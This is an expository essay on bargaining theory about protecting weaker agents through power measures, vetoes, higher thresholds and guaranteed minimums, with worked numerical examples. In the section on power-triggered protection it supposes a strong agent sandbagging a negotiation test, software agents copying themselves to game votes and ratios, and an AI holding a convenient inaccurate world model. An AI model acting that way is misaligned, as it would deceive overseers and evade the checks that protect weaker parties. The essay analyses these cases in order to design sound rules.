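# Protecting weaker agents in multi-agent bargaining: power measures, vetoes, higher thresholds and guaranteed minimums

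## What it means to protect a weaker agent in a bargain

In bargaining, parties who could all gain from working together settle how to divide the gain. A union and an employer bargain over wages, two states over the terms of trade, and a buyer and a seller over a price. The parties rarely have equal power. One may have more money, time or knowledge, or be able to do the others serious damage, and that party usually gets the better terms. Sometimes the weaker party ends up worse off than if it had never met the stronger one.

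Many rules have been devised to protect weaker parties, and four types recur: a measure of power that triggers protection, a veto, a higher approval threshold for terms that favour the powerful, and a guaranteed minimum that no bargain or vote can take away. Whether any of them helps depends a good deal on why the weak party is weak, and bargaining theory can distinguish the possible reasons fairly precisely.

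### The bargaining problem

The standard form of the problem comes from Nash (1950), *The Bargaining Problem*, which describes a negotiation by its possible agreements and its disagreement point. Each agreement is a list of payoffs, which are numbers for how much each party values the outcome. The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails, including any harm the others then do to it. Nash dealt with two parties, and Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out the version for any number. An agreement needs everyone's consent, so any party can block it. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union and a candidate country bargaining over a tariff. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the country does not join.

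Among the agreements that leave nobody below the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is the one that maximizes the product of the parties' gains:

(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ)

Here x₁ is what party 1 gets under the agreement and d₁ is what it gets if there is no agreement, and likewise for the other parties. Nash proved that maximizing this product is the only rule that meets four conditions. First, no other possible agreement would make one party better off without making another worse off. Second, parties in identical positions get identical payoffs. Third, changing the units of a party's payoff doesn't change the deal. Fourth, ruling out agreements that the parties would not have chosen anyway doesn't change the deal either.

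In Nash's example, two people, Bill and Jack, barter small goods without money. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, which leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5. This difference does not in itself show unfairness, because Bill's units cannot be compared with Jack's. If the parties can pay each other, and each values an extra unit of money about the same whether it has little or much, everyone ends up with the same profit over the disagreement point.

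The disagreement point is easy to confuse with the no-interaction baseline, which is what each party would have if it had never dealt with the others. The two coincide in Nash's article because he assumed that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) studies what bargaining with far more capable AI systems would leave to humans. It distinguishes the two because a party that can hurt another can push the victim's disagreement payoff below the victim's baseline, and bargaining guarantees the victim only the disagreement payoff.

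The other is the outside option, which is what a party can get by leaving the negotiation and dealing elsewhere. Economists who model wage talks commonly use it as the disagreement point. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains why that can mislead. In its model, two parties take turns making offers, and either may walk out after refusing one. An outside option then has no effect unless it is worth more than the party would get by staying. If it is, the party gets exactly the value of the option and the other side keeps the rest. A worker who expects 50 from the talks gains nothing by mentioning an offer of 40 from another firm, because nobody believes she would take it. This result depends on the details of the model. If a party can walk out after the *other* side's refusal, several outcomes become possible, and other theorists have reached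 quite different conclusions with a different model.

### A strong agent and two weak ones

Suppose a strong agent S and two weak agents, W1 and W2, can share 100 if all three agree. Alone they would have 30, 25 and 25, a total of 80, so cooperation creates a gain of 20. Suppose also that no agent can harm another and that payoffs work like money. The disagreement point then equals the baseline, and the product (x_S − 30) × (x_W1 − 25) × (x_W2 − 25) is largest when the three factors are equal. Each agent therefore gains about 6.7, which leaves S with 36.7 and each weak agent with 31.7.

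Now suppose S can cut each weak agent to 0 if the talks fail, without losing anything itself. The disagreement point becomes 30, 0 and 0, which leaves a surplus of 70. The same formula gives each agent a third of that surplus, so S gets 53.3 and each weak agent gets 23.3. The weak agents accept because 23.3 is better than 0. S never carries out its threat and no value is wasted, but both weak agents end up with less than the 25 they had before S arrived.

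How much does this depend on the extreme assumption? A few variations, all worked out with the same formula, give an idea.

| What S could do if the talks fail | Disagreement point (S, W1, W2) | Agreement (S, W1, W2) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm nobody | 30, 25, 25 | 36.7, 31.7, 31.7 |
| Ruin both weak agents for free | 30, 0, 0 | 53.3, 23.3, 23.3 |
| Take four fifths of what each has | 30, 5, 5 | 50, 25, 25 |
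| Ruin both, at a cost of 5 to itself | 25, 0, 0 | 50, 25, 25 |
| Ruin W1 only, for free | 30, 0, 25 | 45, 15, 40 |

The weak agents do worse than they would have done alone only when the threat is severe and S loses little by carrying it out. Their payoffs fall well before that point, and at 25 each they gain nothing from a joint project that S could not carry out without them. In the last row, where S can ruin only W1, the other weak agent's payoff rises from 31.7 to 40, because W1 needs a deal so badly that both of its partners profit. Weak agents' interests can therefore conflict, and a rule that relies on them to stand together may fail to protect them.

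The equal split of the gain is partly a convention. With two parties, models of alternating offers lead to the Nash solution as the delay between offers shrinks. With three, Binmore and colleagues report a counterexample by the economist Avner Shaked in which *every* division of the money can be a stable outcome if the agents are patient enough. To get a single division, theorists have to add an assumption, for instance that each agent ignores the history of the talks and always plans the same move in the same situation, or that the agents' expectations about the future are continuous. The resulting division is close to equal for very patient agents. The figures in the table are best read as a benchmark for comparing rules, not as a prediction of what three particular agents would do.

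S's threat to ruin W1 may not be credible. Once W1 has refused, S gains nothing by ruining it, and if doing so would leave S worse off, S has a reason not to. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to threats. In Binmore and colleagues' account of that game, each side first commits itself to what it will do if the talks fail, and the two then bargain with those commitments as the disagreement point. Binmore and colleagues stress that the sides must be committed to their threats, but real commitments of this kind are hard to make. Such commitments may matter less among agents who deal with each other repeatedly. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find the enforcement of threats much less of a problem in repeated games than in Nash's one-off setting.

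### Three sources of weakness

Nash acknowledged that his model was idealized. It ruled out harm without consent and assumed that the parties were equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. A party can still be weak in this model if it has poor alternatives or is more averse to risk than the other side. For example, if W1 could get only 10 alone instead of 25, and no party could threaten another, it would end with 21.7 instead of 31.7, while S would get 41.7 and W2 36.7. W1 would get much less than the others, but still more than twice what it would get alone.

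Exposure to threats is a different kind of weakness, which lies in the gap between an agent's baseline and its disagreement point. Even an agent with excellent alternatives can have this weakness if someone else can destroy those alternatives. Mohseni's model represents the gap separately, as the fraction of its baseline that the weaker side loses when bargaining fails. In the example, S can ruin both weak agents, so that fraction is 1.

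An agent can also be weak because it has less bargaining skill, information or patience. Theorists usually represent this with a bargaining weight, an exponent on each party's gain in the Nash product, with the exponents adding up to 1. When payoffs can be transferred like money, the parties share the gain in proportion to their weights. If S has a weight of 0.8, each weak agent has 0.1, and no one can make threats, S gets 46 and the weak agents get 27 each. Weights cannot push anyone below the disagreement point, so without threats each weak agent always gets at least 25. If S has the same weight and can also ruin the others, it gets 86 and they get 7 each.

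Differences in patience can produce such a weight. In the two-party model that Binmore and colleagues describe, with very short delays between offers, a party that discounts the future at twice the other's rate gets a third of the money. If delay instead costs each party a fixed sum per round, the party with the lower cost can take everything when it makes the first offer. Aversion to risk also weakens a party's position. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, the country and the Union settle on a tariff of one half when neither is averse to risk, and on one third, which favours the Union, when only the country is. An agent with no reserves is likely to be both impatient and averse to risk, so agents with poor alternatives will often have little bargaining power as well.

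Gaps in skill matter in practice for AI agents that negotiate for a principal, the person or organization they represent. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that more capable models took surplus from weaker ones. A bargaining weight does not capture every failure of this kind. For example, an agent that wrongly believes S could ruin it will bargain as if its disagreement payoff were 0, and may accept terms it would reject if it knew S could not.

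### The four devices

A power measure comes into play before anyone makes an offer. Somebody scores the parties on some scale and divides the stronger party's score by the weaker party's to get the power ratio. Protection applies only if the ratio passes a certain level, say 1.5. Everything then hangs on the scale. If the score is what each agent has alone, S stands to each weak agent as 30 to 25, a ratio of 1.2, and the protection stays off. If the score is the damage each could do to the others, S has 50 and the weak agents have 0, and the ratio is infinite. The forum post *Three Notions of “Power”*, by Wentworth, offers a historical case of the same trouble. The Chinese emperor Zhu Di, who reigned from 1402 to 1424, received foreign envoys who brought gifts and made a show of submission, and he often sent them home with gifts worth more. On a scale of dominance he was far ahead. He does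 not seem to have got good terms out of it. (One commenter replies, reasonably, that the core of dominance is the ability to make credible threats, and that such threats do bring bargaining power.)

A veto acts later, when the parties decide on a proposal. In the bargaining problem as Nash and Kıbrıs state it, every party already has a veto, because an agreement needs unanimous consent. This did little for the weak agents in the example, because W1 gets 0 if it refuses its 23.3. A stronger veto lets one party block a decision and keep the status quo, which gives W1 25. The two vetoes are equivalent only if nobody can punish the refusal. The stronger veto therefore needs some way to stop S from retaliating, which may be harder to provide than the veto itself. It also creates a risk of holdout, in which W1 may block a proposal that would not harm it, just to get something in return for its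 consent.

An asymmetric threshold also governs consent, requiring more of it for terms that favour the powerful than for other terms. It makes a difference only where a vote can bind those who lose it, because the threshold cannot be raised if all three agents must already agree to everything. If any two of the three could impose a division on the third, S could offer W1 a little extra and take the rest from W2. A rule that lets two agents approve any division giving S at most 36.7, but requires all three to approve a larger share for S, would let W2 block such a deal when it gives S more than 36.7. The rule would not protect W2 if the other two agreed to give S 36.7 and W1 everything else.

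The guaranteed minimum, or floor, limits what an agreement may contain, regardless of who consents to it. A floor of 25 would rule out the agreement at 23.3 even though both weak agents would sign it. The floor is the most intrusive of the four because it overrides the choice of the agent it protects. In some settings a veto can produce a floor. *Wost Case in Voting and Bargaining* (2021) studies worst-case guarantees and considers three agents choosing among six outcomes. If each agent has one token to strike out an outcome, each can be sure of avoiding its worst. If a randomly drawn agent chooses for all instead, each has a one-in-three chance of its favourite but may face a two-in-three chance of its worst.

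The right device depends on why the agent is weak. If the agent has poor alternatives, a veto is not much use, because refusing only sends it back to those alternatives. A floor above the baseline can help, and so can a threshold that forces S to win more support before it takes most of the gain. If S can make threats, the agent needs protection that extends beyond the agreement, either a veto whose status quo S may not alter or a floor that also holds when talks fail. If the floor applies only to signed agreements, S can refuse to sign and carry out the threat. A veto does little for an agent that lacks the skill to tell good terms from bad ones, but a floor works even if the agent has not understood the contract, provided someone else checks it. The power measure does not fix any of these weaknesses itself. It can only trigger the other devices at the right time, and to do that it has to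 detect the weakness actually present.

### Parts from separate literatures

No published scheme appears to combine all four devices for bargains between unequal agents, though one may exist under another name, for instance in labour law or constitutional design. The devices come from separate literatures, and mostly from authors who were not considering the other devices.

The most closely related work is in voting theory. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should consent to, given what each voter finds acceptable. They argue that an option should fail if too few voters approve it, if it disproportionately burdens a minority, or if a clearly better option exists. To protect minorities, they adapt an older idea called the proportional veto. A group that makes up a third of the voters can rule out roughly the third of the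 options it likes least, but no voter can help block an option she approves. Their preferred rule combines this veto with a threshold by making the group's blocking power also depend on how much approval the challenged option has. However, they define a minority by its size, not its power. In the three-agent example, the weak agents are two of the three voters, so the minority in need of protection would be S.

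*Resourced Authority* (2026) is in some ways closer still, though it is about controlling an AI agent already in use. The people concerned can authorize or halt the agent's work by releasing or withholding its computing budget. Support has to clear a threshold, a broad group of backers counts for more than a few rich ones, and the decision cannot change fixed safety limits. The scheme therefore includes something like a power measure, a threshold, a power to halt and a limit on content. However, it regulates whether a machine may run, not how S, W1 and W2 should divide the 100 or what S may do to the others if they refuse.

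## Measures of power and how well they predict outcomes

In the example of S and the two weak agents, the power ratio is 1.2 when comparing what each agent has alone and 3 when comparing bargaining weights of 3:1:1. The ratio of voting power is 1 if each agent has one vote and the majority decides, and 4 if S also has a veto. A trigger at 1.5 would protect the weak agents in two of these four cases.

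### Payoffs and bargaining weights

The simplest candidate is the ratio of disagreement payoffs, d_S / d_W, which is 1.2 when there are no threats. It would rise to 30/5, or 6, if S could take four fifths of what each weak agent has, so it does respond to threats. Its main flaw is that it depends on where the payoff scale starts. Suppose each agent also owns something worth 100 that bargaining cannot affect. Counting it lowers the ratio from 1.2 to 130/125, or 1.04, so S would prefer to count it because a lower ratio makes S look less powerful. But counting it doesn't change how the Nash solution divides the gain.

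Bargaining weights do not have this problem. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and no threats, S takes 12 of the gain of 20 and each weak agent takes 4. But nobody can observe a weight. An analyst has to assume one, perhaps from the parties' patience, or work backwards from a past bargain:

w_S / w_W = (x_S − d_S) / (x_W − d_W)

The result is only as accurate as the analyst's estimate of the disagreement point. Suppose three equally skilled agents bargain, and S can take half of what each of the two weak agents has. The disagreement point is 30, 12.5 and 12.5, and the agreement is 45, 27.5 and 27.5. An analyst who doesn't know about the threat uses 25 as each weak agent's disagreement payoff, finds gains of 15 for S and 2.5 for each weak agent, and concludes that S has six times each weak agent's weight. The analyst would then think the weak agents need better negotiators, when their problem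 is that S can take half of what they have.

### Voting power

Where a vote can bind the losers, an agent's power depends on how often its vote matters. In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to count this. Imagine the voters joining a coalition one at a time, in every possible order. In each order there is one voter, the pivot, whose arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A voter's index is its share of the pivots:

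φᵢ = (number of orders in which i is the pivot) / n!

Here n is the number of voters, and n! is the number of orders in which they can join, which is six for three voters. Under majority rule with one vote each, the second of the three to join is always the pivot. Each voter comes second in two of the six orders, so each has an index of 1/3 and the ratio is 1.

Now give S a veto, so that a proposal passes only with the consent of S and at least one other agent. The orders come out as follows:

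- S, W1, W2: the pivot is W1
- S, W2, W1: the pivot is W2
- W1, S, W2: the pivot is S
- W2, S, W1: the pivot is S
- W1, W2, S: the pivot is S
- W2, W1, S: the pivot is S

S is the pivot in four orders and each weak agent in one, which gives the ratio of 4.

John Banzhaf's 1965 index ignores the order of joining and counts the winning coalitions that would lose if a given voter left. With S's veto there are three winning coalitions: S with W1, S with W2, and all three together. S is critical to all of them, while each weak agent is critical only when it is S's sole partner. The ratio of S's power to a weak agent's is therefore 3 under the same voting rule. Shapley and Shubik treat every order as equally likely, while Banzhaf treats every coalition as equally likely, and the voting rule doesn't determine which assumption is right.

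In 1971, James Coleman distinguished a voter's power to block from its power to initiate. The power to block is the number of coalitions to which the voter is critical divided by the number of winning coalitions, and the power to initiate is the same number divided by the number of losing coalitions. Three voters can form eight coalitions, including the empty one. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for S and the second is for each weak agent.

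| Voting rule | Shapley–Shubik | Coalitions to which the agent is critical | Power to block | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1/3, 1/3 | 2, 2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Majority, and S has a veto | 2/3, 1/6 | 3, 1 | 1, 1/3 | 3/5, 1/5 |
| Unanimity | 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1/7, 1/7 |

Moving from majority rule to unanimity doubles every agent's power to block action and cuts its power to initiate action from 1/2 to 1/7. The ratio of one agent's power to another's stays at 1, so a trigger based on that ratio can't detect the change, even though a weak agent that mainly wants to keep what it has would notice it immediately.

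Vote counts are a poor guide to power. If S has two votes, the others have one each, and a proposal needs three of the four votes, then S has the veto shown in the table's second row. S has twice as many votes as each of the others but four times as much power on the Shapley-Shubik index. All of these indices leave out what the voters want and what they can do to each other outside the vote, so S's veto may help it more or less in actual bargaining than its index indicates.

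### Dependence on the other party

The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in 1962 that power belongs to a relationship and not to a person. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B's dependence on A grows with how much B wants what A controls, and shrinks with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Emerson gave dependence no unit, but one way to measure it is the fraction of its payoff B would lose if A refused to deal, (x_B − d_B) / x_B. In the example without threats, a weak agent would lose 21 percent and S 18 percent, a ratio of about 1.2. If S can ruin the weak agents, they would lose everything and S would lose 44 percent, a ratio of 2.3. These numbers cannot predict the agreement, because computing them requires the agreed payoffs.

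Emerson's idea is more useful as a guide to changing the balance of power. B can learn to want less of what A offers, or find another supplier. It can ally with A's other possible partners, so that A has no alternative to dealing with them, or give A something A comes to value more.

### The capability and reach of AI systems

Rating scores summarize how often one system beats another. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, A's expected score against B is

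1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, whether the ratings are 1400 and 1200 or 2400 and 2200. Dividing one rating by the other is therefore meaningless, though dividing the expected scores is not, and gives 3.2 in both cases. Whether such scores predict what AI agents win in negotiations is a question for experiments.

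Other measures are meant to capture how much of the world an agent can influence. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined an agent's *empowerment* as the maximum information its actions can carry about the state that follows them. An agent that can reliably bring about any of eight states has three bits of empowerment, and an agent whose actions make no difference to the state that follows has none.

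Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from goals instead. They want to build AI agents, which they call robots, whose aim is to increase the power of the people around them. For each goal a person might have, the robot estimates the probability V that the person would reach it, given their mistakes, their knowledge and what everyone else is likely to do. The person's power is then

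W = log₂ Σ V^ζ

with the sum running over all possible goals. Someone who can be sure of reaching any one of k goals has log₂ k bits. If the exponent ζ is greater than 1, reliability counts. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth one bit, and a choice between two coin tosses, with four different possible results, is worth nothing. The robot never needs to know what the person actually wants. It also has a reason to keep the menu short, since people who make mistakes will more often miss their goal on a long one.

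To combine people's scores, the robot minimizes a sum in which each person contributes 2^(−W). A person who loses a last choice between two things drops from one bit to zero, which adds 1/2 to the sum. Anyone else with at least one bit contributes at most 1/2, so no gain to that person can make up for the loss. When people have many options, taking one from a person with k of them can be offset by giving two to someone else with k, or five to someone with 2k.

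This protects people at the bottom, but it does not compare their power with the machine's. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the robot might gain more power than the person it helps, for example by doing research whose results only it can understand. A regulator also cannot compare two agents by dividing one's bits by the other's, because an agent with 16 sure options has twice the bits of an agent with four but four times the options, and the score can be zero or negative. In the one experiment, a robot and a person shared a small grid world with a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way. Only one person was present, so the experiment did not test competition for power between people.

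### Predicting disputes and negotiations

Scholars of international relations have used power ratios the longest. Most of them use the Composite Indicator of National Capability (CINC). *The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter with worked analyses, explains that CINC averages a country's share of six world totals: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, population and urban population. Dividing one country's score by another's gives a power ratio.

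Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the standard ratio of capabilities was barely better than random guessing at predicting who came out ahead in militarized disputes between states. They then used machine-learning models to estimate the probability that one country would beat the other from the separate components underlying the ratio. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations score predicts an order of magnitude better, though it may still leave much unexplained, since the ratio predicted so little. When Carroll and Kenkel put their score into 18 other studies that had used the old ratio as a control, the models' statistical fit usually improved, including on data not used to fit them.

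The data evidently contained useful information that the ratio left out. CINC gives steel and soldiers equal weight for every pair of states, although steel may matter a great deal between two industrial powers and hardly at all between two neighbours with rifles. The finding doesn't transfer directly to bargains, because states whose relative strength is obvious may settle before a dispute starts. The remaining disputes would then be the ones whose outcomes are hard to predict.

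Carroll and Kenkel also repeated an older study of power and benefits and reached a different conclusion. In their version, conflict is always most likely when the state that benefits least from the existing arrangement has a preponderance of power. Knowing what each side already gets, as well as how strong it is, therefore helps predict conflict.

The textbook chapter treats the choice of measure as less important, because the available measures correlate strongly with each other. But measures that agree about most pairs of countries can still disagree about the close cases, where predictions are useful. The chapter's own analysis of pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014 gives another reason for caution. Stronger countries were more likely to start confrontations, but pairs with a bigger imbalance had fewer of them. The author treats this as a contradiction and admits to having no explanation.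 Both results could be true if unequal pairs seldom have confrontations and the stronger side starts most of those that occur. In both analyses, the power ratio hardly changed the predicted chance of a confrontation.

Studies of negotiation also include cases in which resources fail to predict results. A colleague of the negotiation scholar Jeffrey Rubin recalls in Tufts Magazine that the two of them examined numerous talks between small and large countries, and that some of the small ones did surprisingly well, for instance by building relationships with strong third parties. Such cases show that small countries can do well against large ones, but not how often they do. Zartman and Rubin argue in *Power and Negotiation* that talks between unequal countries tend to be more efficient and effective than talks between equals. This does not necessarily favor the weaker country, since a quick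 surrender is also efficient. *The Importance of Power Balance in Nuclear Arms Negotiations* reports that theorists still dispute the claim, and defends a modified version using two cases, the Cuban Missile Crisis and the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

Zartman and Rubin define power as an act intended to move the other party, rejecting the usual definitions of power as a resource or an ability. Defining power as the ability to get one's way is a problem because the winner is then by definition the more powerful party, so no result could count against the measure. But a legal trigger can hardly use Zartman and Rubin's definition, because the trigger has to work before anyone has acted.

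Even in a game with known rules, it can be hard to tell who is weak. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes three legislators, Alice, Bob and Carol, who divide a dollar by majority vote. Alice proposes first, then Bob, then Carol, and if all three proposals fail, each receives a default payoff. If the defaults are 20, 30 and 50 cents respectively, Carol gets nothing even though her default is the highest. In a third round, she would buy Alice's vote for 20 cents and keep 80. Bob foresees this, so in the second round he would buy Alice's vote for the same 20 cents and leave Carol with nothing. Carol therefore gains nothing by waiting, and in the first round Alice can keep the whole dollar with Carol's vote.

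Agranov and colleagues ran games of this sort with students. In two-round games at the University of California, Irvine, most proposers offered a real share to just one partner, and nearly two thirds of those offers went to the partner who was strong in theory but had the lower default. The default payoffs predicted whom these students would target, even though the other partner was the better choice in theory. In three-round games, the first proposers averaged less than half the money at both universities in the study, which neither the simple measure nor the sophisticated one would have predicted.

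### When a ratio triggers protection

Once a power score has legal consequences, the measured parties have a reason to manipulate it. Suppose a law guarantees each weak agent 30 whenever S's baseline ratio exceeds 1.5, and S has 38 alone, a ratio of 1.52. Without the law, the Nash solution would give S 42 and the weak agents 29 each. With it, S gets 40. But if S destroys one unit of its own wealth, the ratio falls to 1.48, the guarantee no longer applies, and S gets 41.3, a gain of 1.3. Weak agents can also gain by destroying their own wealth. When S has 37, W1 can destroy half a unit, which raises the ratio to 1.51, so that W1 gets 30 instead of 29.3.

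S might also hide what it can do. Hiding the power to make threats is difficult, because a threat works only if the weak agents believe it, and they can report it. But S can use bargaining skill without announcing it, so it could deliberately do badly on a negotiation test and then do well in the real negotiation. The problem is worse if the strong party does the measuring. Heitzig and Potham's robot computes people's power from its own model of the world, and they warn that faulty training could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model. Their analysis also allows for the robot to leave people with false beliefs about each other when the truth would make them less able to reach their goals.

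Software agents can also split or copy themselves. If S divides into two agents that would each have 15 alone, each half looks weaker than W1 by baseline payoffs, with a ratio of 0.6. If the project needs everyone's consent, four parties share the gain of 20 and each gets 5. The two halves end with 40 between them, compared with 36.7 for the undivided S, and the weak agents drop from 31.7 to 30 each. Voting has the same weakness. If S makes one copy of itself and each agent has a vote, a majority takes three of the four votes, so S and its copy can block any proposal. The ratio is 1 under an index that treats the four as separate voters, but 4 under one that treats S and its copy as a single voter. With a second copy, S would control three of the five votes and could pass any proposal without the other agents.

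Coalitions raise the opposite question of whether to add the weak agents' scores together. W1 and W2 have a combined score of 50 and S has 30, so a regulator who added their scores would conclude that they need no protection. *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* argues against adding partners' power in this way, because partners compete with each other and leave the effort to others. In the deterrence model in *Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos, 2026), a more capable coalition may deter a challenger better or worse, depending on how much one great power dominates the coalition. Both works concern war, but W1 and W2 could just as easily disagree over what each should contribute to a joint defence.

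Joining forces can leave the weak agents worse off in the Nash model, because they then share one veto instead of holding one each. If W1 and W2 bargain as one party, S gets 10 of the gain of 20 and they split the other 10, so each of them ends with 30 instead of 31.7. If S needed only one of them for its project, they would do better to join forces, because separately they would undercut each other.

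A single score also hides differences between issues. *Three Notions of “Power”* gives the example of Benjamin Jesty, a dairy farmer who in 1774 protected his family from smallpox by infecting them with cowpox. Louis XV of France, despite his wealth and authority, died of smallpox the same year. Money works as a common scale of power where people can trade everything, but nobody was selling reliable protection against smallpox. Differences between kinds of power can also matter in themselves. *Power Mismatch and Civil Conflict* (Morelli, Ogliari and Hong, 2023) found that the imbalance between an ethnic group's political and military power is crucial to whether the group is likely to enter a conflict. Averaging the two scores would hide that imbalance.

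### Sliding scales and other repairs

The abrupt change at the cut-off is the easiest fault to fix. Protection can grow gradually with the ratio, so that a small error in the score causes only a small error in the protection. But if the guarantee simply rose as S got stronger, S's payoff would fall as it grew, and it would still have a reason to stay small. A better scale gives the weak agents back only part of what they lose as S gets stronger. Suppose they recover half of what they lose when S's baseline payoff rises above the original 30. With S at 38, they get 30.3 each and S gets 39.3. If S destroys a unit, it gets 39.0, so it no longer gains by doing so.

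A regulator can counter copying and splitting by counting all agents under common control as one party. This works as long as the regulator can find out who controls each agent. It is less clear how to treat copies of one model that serve different principals but tend to make the same choices.

Measuring power separately for each issue would account for an agent that is strong on some issues and weak on others. S might count as strong on computing resources and weak on local knowledge, so only the terms about computing would need protection. But the parties usually trade across issues, so S could accept the protected terms and recover its losses elsewhere in the contract, and somebody would still have to check the whole package.

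A learned score like Carroll and Kenkel's could replace the crude ratio if there were a good record of past bargains to learn from. But no country in their data had a reason to produce less steel to lower its score, whereas agents facing a legal trigger based on such a score would have a reason to lower theirs. The alternative is a guaranteed minimum equal to what each weak agent has alone, which requires an estimate of that payoff but no ratio. S would want the estimate low and the weak agents would want it high, but S could no longer escape the rule by looking weaker than it is.

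## Bargaining theory on guaranteed minimums

A guaranteed minimum of 25 for each weak agent can mean two things. It can ban any agreement that gives a weak agent less than 25, much as a minimum wage bans some contracts. Or it can ensure that a weak agent still has 25 if the talks fail, as effective protection from S would. If S can ruin both weak agents at no loss to itself, each weak agent gets 25 under the ban and 31.7 under the protection.

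### A limit on agreements or a new disagreement point

A ban does nothing about the threat itself, so the disagreement point stays at 30, 0 and 0. The parties still maximize

(x_S − 30) × x_W1 × x_W2

but only over agreements that give each weak agent at least 25. Suppose W1 gets exactly 25. S and W2 then have 45 to share beyond S's 30, and an equal split would leave W2 with 22.5, which the ban also rules out. Both weak agents therefore end up at the floor, and S gets the remaining 50.

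If the weak agents each keep 25 when the talks fail, the disagreement point moves to 30 for S and 25 for each weak agent, as if S could not harm anyone. The parties again split a surplus of 20 equally, so S ends with 36.7 and each weak agent with 31.7.

The same calculation works for other floors. In each cell below, the first figure is S's payoff and the second is each weak agent's.

| Floor for each weak agent | Ban on agreements below the floor | Floor guaranteed when talks fail |
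|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.3, 23.3 | 46.7, 26.7 |
| 20 | 53.3, 23.3 | 40, 30 |
| 25 | 50, 25 | 36.7, 31.7 |
| 30 | 40, 30 | 33.3, 33.3 |
| 35 | 30, 35 | 30, 35 |

Guaranteeing a mere 10 when the talks fail does more for the weak agents than banning every agreement below 25. The ban catches up only at 35, where S has nothing left to gain from a deal. (The last two rows assume that an outsider tops up the weak agents when the talks fail, since alone they have only 25. If S had to pay for a guarantee of 30, its own disagreement payoff would drop to 20 and it would end with 26.7, less than if it had never met them.)

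A ban at 20 changes nothing because of the fourth of Nash's conditions, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nash defended it by imagining two rational people who agree that a certain bargain would be fair. They should also be willing to promise not to attempt some of the other bargains, and that promise gives them no reason to change their minds about the fair one. A ban at 20 likewise removes only options the parties would not have used, since they were already going to give each weak agent 23.3.

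Lost options may matter more to real negotiators. If S can no longer open with an offer of 5, it may end up conceding more. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky dropped Nash's condition in 1975, and their solution gives the parties gains in proportion to the most each could have gained. A ban at 20 changes the outcome under that rule, because S could now gain at most 30, while each weak agent could still gain as much as 50. Dividing the surplus of 70 in the ratio 30:50:50 leaves S with a total of 46.2 and each weak agent with 26.9, up from 23.3.

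A ban works however well S bargains. With weights of 3:1:1 and the threat in place, S would get 72 and the weak agents 14 each. A ban at 25 changes the payoffs to 50, 25 and 25, the same as with equal weights. But a ban that covers only one weak agent comes partly at the other's expense. With equal weights and a floor of 25 for W1 alone, the payoffs are 52.5, 25 and 22.5, so W2 loses as much as S does.

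In the model of Binmore and colleagues, an outside option works like a ban because it limits what a party will accept without changing the point from which the parties measure their gains. Ray and Vohra (2024) derive a similar result for groups. In their solution, the parties maximize the product of their gains over the disagreement point, and what a group could get by itself only restricts which agreements are possible. For example, if W1 and W2 could earn 60 together without S, this would not help them in the case without threats, because they already get a total of 63.3 there.

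Some negotiating software uses the disagreement payoff as the guaranteed minimum. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) describes a system that starts from random payoffs and refines them step by step. In the last steps, a penalty pushes each payoff up to the party's minimum and all of them towards the Nash solution. Every proposal met the minimums. For closeness to the Nash solution, the system scored 99 percent on artificial data but only 54 percent on CaSiNo, a collection of human negotiations. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum alone allows very unequal results. Such a minimum would be 0 for an agent that S can ruin.

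### How the solutions treat the weaker party

Weak agents cannot rely on a more favourable bargaining solution instead of a guaranteed minimum, because the four solutions compared here all start from the disagreement point and none protects a weak agent from a threat that lowers it. When payoffs can be transferred like money and nobody makes threats, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian (equal-gain) solutions all give S 36.7 and the other two parties 31.7 each. The weighted Nash solution, with weights of 3:1:1, gives S 42 and the others only 29 each. If S can ruin the others without loss to itself, the three unweighted solutions all give S 53.3 and the others 23.3 each.

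The solutions differ when money matters more to one party than to the other. Suppose S and a poor agent W divide 100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. S's payoff is simply its money. W's payoff is the square root of its money m, so the first unit is worth as much to W as the next three together. The Nash solution maximizes

(100 − m) × √m

which gives W 33.3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its best possible payoff, so that (100 − m)/100 = √m/10, and W gets 38.2. If S has three times W's bargaining weight, the weighted Nash solution leaves W only 14.3.

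The egalitarian solution equalizes the two payoffs, so it could give W almost anything, depending on the scale used to compare them. If one unit of S's payoff counts the same as one unit of W's, then √m = 100 − m and W gets 90.5. Multiplying W's payoff by ten describes its preferences just as well, but W then gets 38.2. A mediator who wanted to use this solution would first have to decide how to weigh W's satisfaction against S's.

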